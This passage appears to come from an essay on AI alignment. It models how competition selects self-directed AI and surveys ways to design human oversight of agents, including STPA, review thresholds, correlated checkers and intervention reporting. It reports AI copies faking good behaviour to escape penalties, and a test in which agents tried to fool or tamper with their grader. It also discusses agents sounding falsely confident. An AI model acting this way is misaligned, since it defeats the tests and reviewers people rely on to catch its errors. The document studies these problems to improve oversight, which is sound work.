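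Alignment may persist under competition and still be too weak for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people and that the harm grows as AI becomes more numerous. An AI that depends completely on people for restoration can't drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers would collapse first, but this limit doesn't apply to an AI that can restore itself. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations in only 52% of runs. The results differed because the random failures happened at different times.

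Punishing bad AI works only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. In Lo and Zhao's example, people misjudge 10% of copies and penalise those that seem self-directed by cutting the number of new copies each can make. A cut of less than about 12% is too weak to make helping worthwhile. Above about 56%, honest copies lose so much from false accusations that faking good behaviour becomes a better strategy. Lo and Zhao see signs of this in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, where much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

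### Objections to the model

Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of parameters such as the cost of alignment. They also assume how AI affects the size of the human population instead of deriving it from a model of the economy. The results are therefore most useful for showing which changes would make matters better or worse.

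The model assumes that the copies in a lineage decide independently, but copies of the same AI tend to behave alike. If they all did the same thing in each generation, competition would favour a lineage that was entirely aligned or entirely self-directed rather than a mixed one. The incentive to help could still exist, but the percentages in the table would no longer apply.

The changes may also be very slow. In some simulations, AI began highly aligned after a period of human control and took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach its long-run level of alignment. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, which would leave people plenty of time to notice and respond. Alignment can fade much faster if people stop judging altogether. In another example, where helping carries a 5% penalty, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed AI falls by over 90% within one human generation.

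The biggest objection is that AI, unlike a wild animal, has designers. A company can retrain a model that behaves badly, and customers can refuse to buy it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human organisations influence which AI spreads. They could reply that companies compete too, so a company that accepts the cost of alignment may lose customers to one that doesn't. That reply is strongest if nobody regulates the competition.

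Alignment in the model also depends only on what an AI does, not on its goals. An agent that cared about people might choose to stay dependent on them, even if independence would help it spread. But if other agents made themselves independent and nobody stopped them, they would eventually outnumber it. Aligning one company's agents would not be enough to prevent this.

Good incentives would also not be enough without good ways of judging agents. People can support well-behaved AI only if they can recognise it, and in the example they have to be right about six times out of seven before their support makes any difference. A society steering AI through rewards would therefore depend heavily on tests of individual agents, like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and on agents not learning to fool those tests.

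## What would change in practice if the whole system were the target?

The usual test of an AI agent gives it a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. A team that wanted to align the whole human-machine system would also have to design the jobs of the people around the agent, look for dangers in how the people and the agent work together, and test them together before release. Engineers in other fields already have methods for much of this, and researchers have begun to adapt some of those methods to AI.

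### Describing every human job

The team would first list everyone the system needs, from the person who sets its goals to the person accountable for its failures. For each role, it would write down how much time the person has, what information they see and what they are authorized to do. This work falls mainly to the company that deploys the agent, because it decides how many people to employ and how busy they are. With such a list, an office could see before buying the software that a role like the welfare caseworker's allows too little time.

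*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives such a list for software security. An operator approves or carries out individual actions. A supervisor sets limits within which the AI may act alone, watches it and can stop it. An accountable owner decides what the software should do and answers for the result. The paper also gives a measurement for each condition of good oversight. For instance, a company would check whether operators have enough time by comparing the time they have with the time a competent reviewer needs, and it would run timed drills to check whether anyone can stop the system in practice.

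People also have to want to do the job well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 experts in psychology or computer science to check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on the AI's weaknesses or on borderline marks, and they wanted clearer responsibilities and to compare notes with other reviewers. These opinions from a small group are weak evidence that such changes would help people catch more errors, but the changes would take little effort to try.

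A design for the whole system may still leave some tasks entirely to AI. Ghanem would let an AI act without approval if its actions are easy to undo, can do little harm, have a reliable automatic check and are out of reach of attackers. One example is searching for bugs in a sealed-off copy of a program. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems searched for software flaws under rules that banned human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones that were previously unknown. Having a person approve every step would probably have slowed the work with little benefit.

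The list is easy to write but may be hard to act on, because giving reviewers enough time means employing more of them or giving the agent less to do. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will require competent overseers with real authority but do not set a minimum time for a decision.

### Who can do a task, and who can help

Once the team knows who is involved, it has to work out how they will depend on each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) introduces a method for this called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks a job into subtasks and works out who could do each one and who could support them. One colour shows whether the performer can do the subtask alone, can do it alone but not always reliably, needs help, or can't do it. Another shows whether a partner's help would be essential, would make the work more reliable, would make it more efficient, or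 is impossible. The designer then swaps the roles and repeats the exercise.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 DARPA contest, in which remote operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through disaster-response tasks. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. Part of their analysis looked roughly like this:

| Subtask | Robot | Operator's help |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Can't do it | Essential |
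| Walk without falling | Can do it | Almost none, because of a half-second delay |
| Position the hand | Can do it, but not always reliably | Makes it more reliable |
| Check the grip | Can't do it | Essential |

To help, the operator has to be able to see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next and change it. The team learned this when it automated the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during the playback, so the attempts kept failing. The team then let her see each movement in advance and alter, repeat or skip it. Over five hose tasks in the contest, the team ran 50 of these recorded sequences, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

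The team scored 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but it is one team's result, and the team may have had better programmers. Johnson and colleagues say the method also saved them time, because they spent none of their nine months of preparation on software to recognise a hose. That was sensible for one operator with one robot, but it would be much less sensible if the operator had to look after twenty robots.

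The same kind of table would work for an office agent. The agent may be able to delete old customer records, but a manager may be the only one who knows that a lawsuit requires the company to keep some of them. The agent would then need to show her the records and wait for her reply before deleting them.

### A hazard analysis of drug orders

Interdependence analysis is mostly about making the work go well. To find out how it could go badly, engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Traditional methods look for parts that might fail, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes car ferries in Washington State that came to a standstill because hire cars could not drive off. The hire company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved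 with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read patients' records and draft drug orders, which a doctor then approves or rejects. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death or injury, and the dangerous situations that could lead to them. The dangerous situations here are that a patient receives a drug that is unsafe for them or doesn't receive one they urgently need.

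Next they draw a diagram of who controls whom. The hospital's managers are at the top, because they decide how many drafts each doctor reviews. The doctor is below them, followed by the agent, the pharmacy and nurses, and the patient's treatment. Instructions go down and information comes back up.

The analysts then take each instruction and consider four ways in which it could be dangerous. For the doctor's approval, they might find these:

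| What is wrong with the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| She doesn't give it | An urgent antibiotic waits in her queue overnight |
| She gives it when she shouldn't | She approves penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it |
| She gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She approves a new blood thinner before cancelling the old one |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A daily dose continues after the patient's kidneys begin to fail |

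Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. The doctor might approve the penicillin because the draft mentions no allergies. The only record of the allergy is in a scanned letter that the agent couldn't read, and the draft doesn't list unreadable documents. The agent has accurately reported what it found, and the doctor has approved an order that fits the information she had. The system gives her no feedback about what the agent missed, just as Uber's safety driver in Tempe had no feedback about the braking delay.

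A test of the agent alone could easily miss this problem, particularly if all the test records were typed. The analysts would turn it into a requirement that the doctor know, before approving an order, whether the allergy record is complete. The agent could meet this requirement by listing the documents it failed to read. Alternatively, a clerk could type up old letters, or the ordering software could block approval until someone had asked the patient about allergies.

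Other dangers involve more people. The doctor and the pharmacist may each assume that the other will check the dose. A nurse may report a rash to the doctor, but if the report never reaches the agent, the agent could draft a prescription for the same drug the next day. Managers who double the number of drafts per shift may never find out how many more errors get through.

According to Leveson and Thomas, when STPA was compared with older methods, it found every cause they found and many more, and took much less time and money. In some cases, there had been a real accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA identified its cause. But Leveson and Thomas promote the method, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls the work labour-intensive. That paper describes an AI tool for doing some of it. The tool can also make mistakes, so its developers applied STPA to it and found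 dangers such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors.

STPA is also designed to analyze the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so the hospital would still need tests to find out how often its doctors approve a dangerous order.

Companies in several industries already use STPA. Its use on the most advanced AI is recent, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The paper derives a requirement that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. To meet this requirement in practice, a company would have to recheck its oversight whenever it upgraded the model.

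### Testing an agent with its reviewers

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to work out how much human review an agent needs for a particular job. Most of the team works at the data-work company Scale AI. In their example, a medical audit, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan, and states how confident it is. The hospital accepts the more confident answers and sends the rest to a clinician.

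The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose, for each system, the confidence level below which a person should review the answer. They then tested those levels, unchanged, on the other half, so that a good result couldn't come merely from fitting the cases used to choose them.

If the hospital accepts a fraction *c* of the answers without review, a fraction *a* of those are right, and reviewers get a fraction *h* of the others right, the overall accuracy is

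*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to review and got about 83.8% of the rest right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, *R* is 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 85.6%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as Sonnet 5 when each worked alone (72.8% against 72.5%). But to show with 95% confidence that overall accuracy was at least 76%, it had to send 39.2% of cases to review, about a third more than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted whether it was right. A hospital that tested only the agents would have thought them equally good, and could have chosen the one that needed many more hours of clinicians' time.

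The biggest weakness is that no clinicians reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed the reviewers' 90% accuracy, which may be optimistic, since the cases that go to review are probably harder and people in other experiments have been poor at correcting AI. However, Chatrath and colleagues also calculated that reviewers would need to be right 67.7% of the time for the system with Sonnet 5 to meet the target, and 80.5% of the time with GPT-5.4. If overworked clinicians got 75% right, only the system with Sonnet 5 would meet the target.

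### Busy and absent supervisors

The hospital in the drug-order example could test how well its doctors catch errors under pressure by adding known errors to the agent's drafts and varying the pace. If the doctors caught 90% of the errors at 10 drafts an hour, 85% at 20 and 40% at 40, the hospital would know not to go much above 20. Waymo, by contrast, discovered the limits of its remote staff during the San Francisco power cut, when its cars were already blocking streets.

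The hospital should also test what happens when nobody answers. A vitamin order can safely wait until morning, but if an urgent antibiotic order is still waiting after a few minutes, the agent should alert another doctor. Aurora's trucks already have a fallback for when nobody answers.

These tests could also settle a disagreement about how to use reviewers. Ghanem predicts that when an agent takes a very large number of actions, people will catch more errors by checking a sample and strictly limiting what the agent can do alone than by approving every action. This seems likely, because people who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to stop reading them, but Ghanem has not tested it.

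### Do the checkers make the same mistakes?

A company that can't afford enough human reviewers may use another AI to check the agent's work. This helps much less if both make the same mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the rate at which flaws get past the checker by the rate expected if the agent and checker made mistakes independently.

Suppose an AI writes flawed code 10% of the time, and its checker misses 20% of the flaws that testers plant from other sources. If the AI's and the checker's mistakes are unrelated, 2% of programs will be flawed and pass the check. If 6% do, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 3, because the checker is missing 60% of the AI's flaws.

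Buying the checker from a different company may not solve this, because AI developers train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the versions still tended to fail together where the instructions were difficult or ambiguous. Ordinary software that tests for a specific fault is a more independent checker, though it can find only the faults its programmers thought of. If the instructions are wrong, a checker that relies on them can't detect the error, so the person who knows what the program is for has to notice it.

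A company could measure human checkers in the same way. A doctor who reads the agent's draft first may adopt its mistake, so she could write down the drug she expects before reading the draft. That would use up much of the time the agent saves, so it probably makes sense only for the most dangerous drugs.

Ghanem's proposal relies entirely on other people's experiments. To use it, a company would need to collect many known flaws, keep them secret from the AI's developers, and test with them again after every model update. That is a moderate cost for a bank or a software company, and much cheaper than a second checker that adds almost nothing.

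### Training agents to ask for help and hand over work

The agent's developer can also train it to be easier to work with. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops for a person at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent decides that it needs help. A checkpoint needs no special training, but escalation depends on the agent's judgement.

The scoring during training affects that judgement. If an agent gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a request for help, it should always guess. If it instead loses 4 points for a wrong answer, an agent with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is negative when *p* is below 80%, so it should then ask for help. If it also loses half a point for each request, to reflect the person's time, it should ask only when *p* is below 70%. Without that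 penalty, it might interrupt people too often, and Safin and Balta warn that frequent or vague requests erode people's trust.

This works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested were not very good at this. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they were more confident in the right one 56% to 71% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, and it passed only under a rule that sent every case to a person.

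Handing over is a separate skill, which a developer could train by stopping the agent at random points, giving the unfinished work to someone who hasn't seen it, and rewarding the agent according to how quickly and accurately that person finishes. For a drug order, a good handover would list what the agent had checked, what it couldn't find and what it was about to do. The Air France co-pilots got almost none of this information from their autopilot. Using people for every training attempt would be very expensive, so developers would probably use another AI instead and occasionally check that its results matched those of people.

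Claude Code's questions to its users, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, suggest that developers already take some of this seriously.

### Publishing how often people step in

Customers and regulators can't judge a human-machine system without knowing how much the people in it do. A company could publish how often those people intervene, how long each intervention takes and what their working conditions are. The driverless vehicle companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often people intervene. But Waymo has published how many assistants are on duty, and Anthropic has published how often its own staff intervene in Claude Code sessions, so companies can publish at least some of this information.

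The three figures need to be read together. Suppose two taxi companies each report ten interventions per 1,000 trips. At the first, an intervention takes ten seconds and each worker supports five cars. At the second, an intervention takes five minutes, and each worker supports fifty cars and is near the end of a 12-hour shift. The second company's workers spend 30 times as much time on interventions per trip and are far more likely to be overwhelmed in an emergency.

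The main risk is that companies would try to improve the figure instead of the service. A company could tell its staff to intervene less, or train its agents not to ask for help. Regulators should require it to publish accidents and serious errors alongside the interventions. They could also protect trade secrets by delaying the figures' release by a year. Reporting would cost little, because a company that pays people to help its machines almost certainly records when they do it.

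### The agent still needs training and tests

None of these practices replaces improving the agent itself. In the medical audit study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5, working alone, were each right in 75.7% of cases and needed review in 21.3% and 22.4% of cases, respectively. Kimi K2.7 Code was right in 65.9% and needed review in 67.7%. A more accurate agent usually leaves people with less to correct, though the results for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 show that the relationship is loose.

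Honesty matters even more, because reviewing just the least confident answers works only if the agent reports its confidence truthfully. If it learned to sound certain about answers it had made up, nobody would check them. Similarly, a doctor can't make good use of the agent's list of unreadable documents if the list is incomplete. The hospital could check some of the agent's reports against other sources, but if it had to check them all, the agent would hardly be worth having.

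### The cost of testing every site

A serious objection to whole-system testing is that it is slow, costly and specific to one site. A trial with real doctors might take months, and the developer may release a new model before it ends. The trial's results may not apply to a hospital with fewer pharmacists. The developer of an agent with millions of users can't test it with all of them.

Some of the cost is avoidable. When people review an answer only after the agent has finished, a company can save the agent's work and try many different review rules on it without running the agent again. Under Chatrath and colleagues' scheme, a hospital that changes its accuracy target or its estimate of its reviewers only has to redo the calculation, but it has to run the agent again if it changes the model, the tools or the kind of patient. A company can't reuse saved work this way when people step in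 halfway through a task, because each intervention changes what the agent does next. Testing that kind of oversight will remain expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for work that could do serious harm.

Differences between sites are also a reason to run the tests. If an agent is safe in a hospital where doctors have five minutes for each order and dangerous in one where they have thirty seconds, a single certificate for both would be wrong about one of them.

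The developer and the hospitals could also share the work. The developer could test the agent on a wide range of cases and state how accurate its human reviewers need to be, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5. Each hospital would then test its own reviewers on the sort of cases the agent would send them. If they got 80 out of 100 right, the hospital could be 95% confident that their true rate was above about 72%, which exceeds the required 67.7%. At ten minutes a case, this would take about 17 hours of clinicians' time. A small clinic that couldn't spare that long probably wouldn't have enough time for the reviews either.
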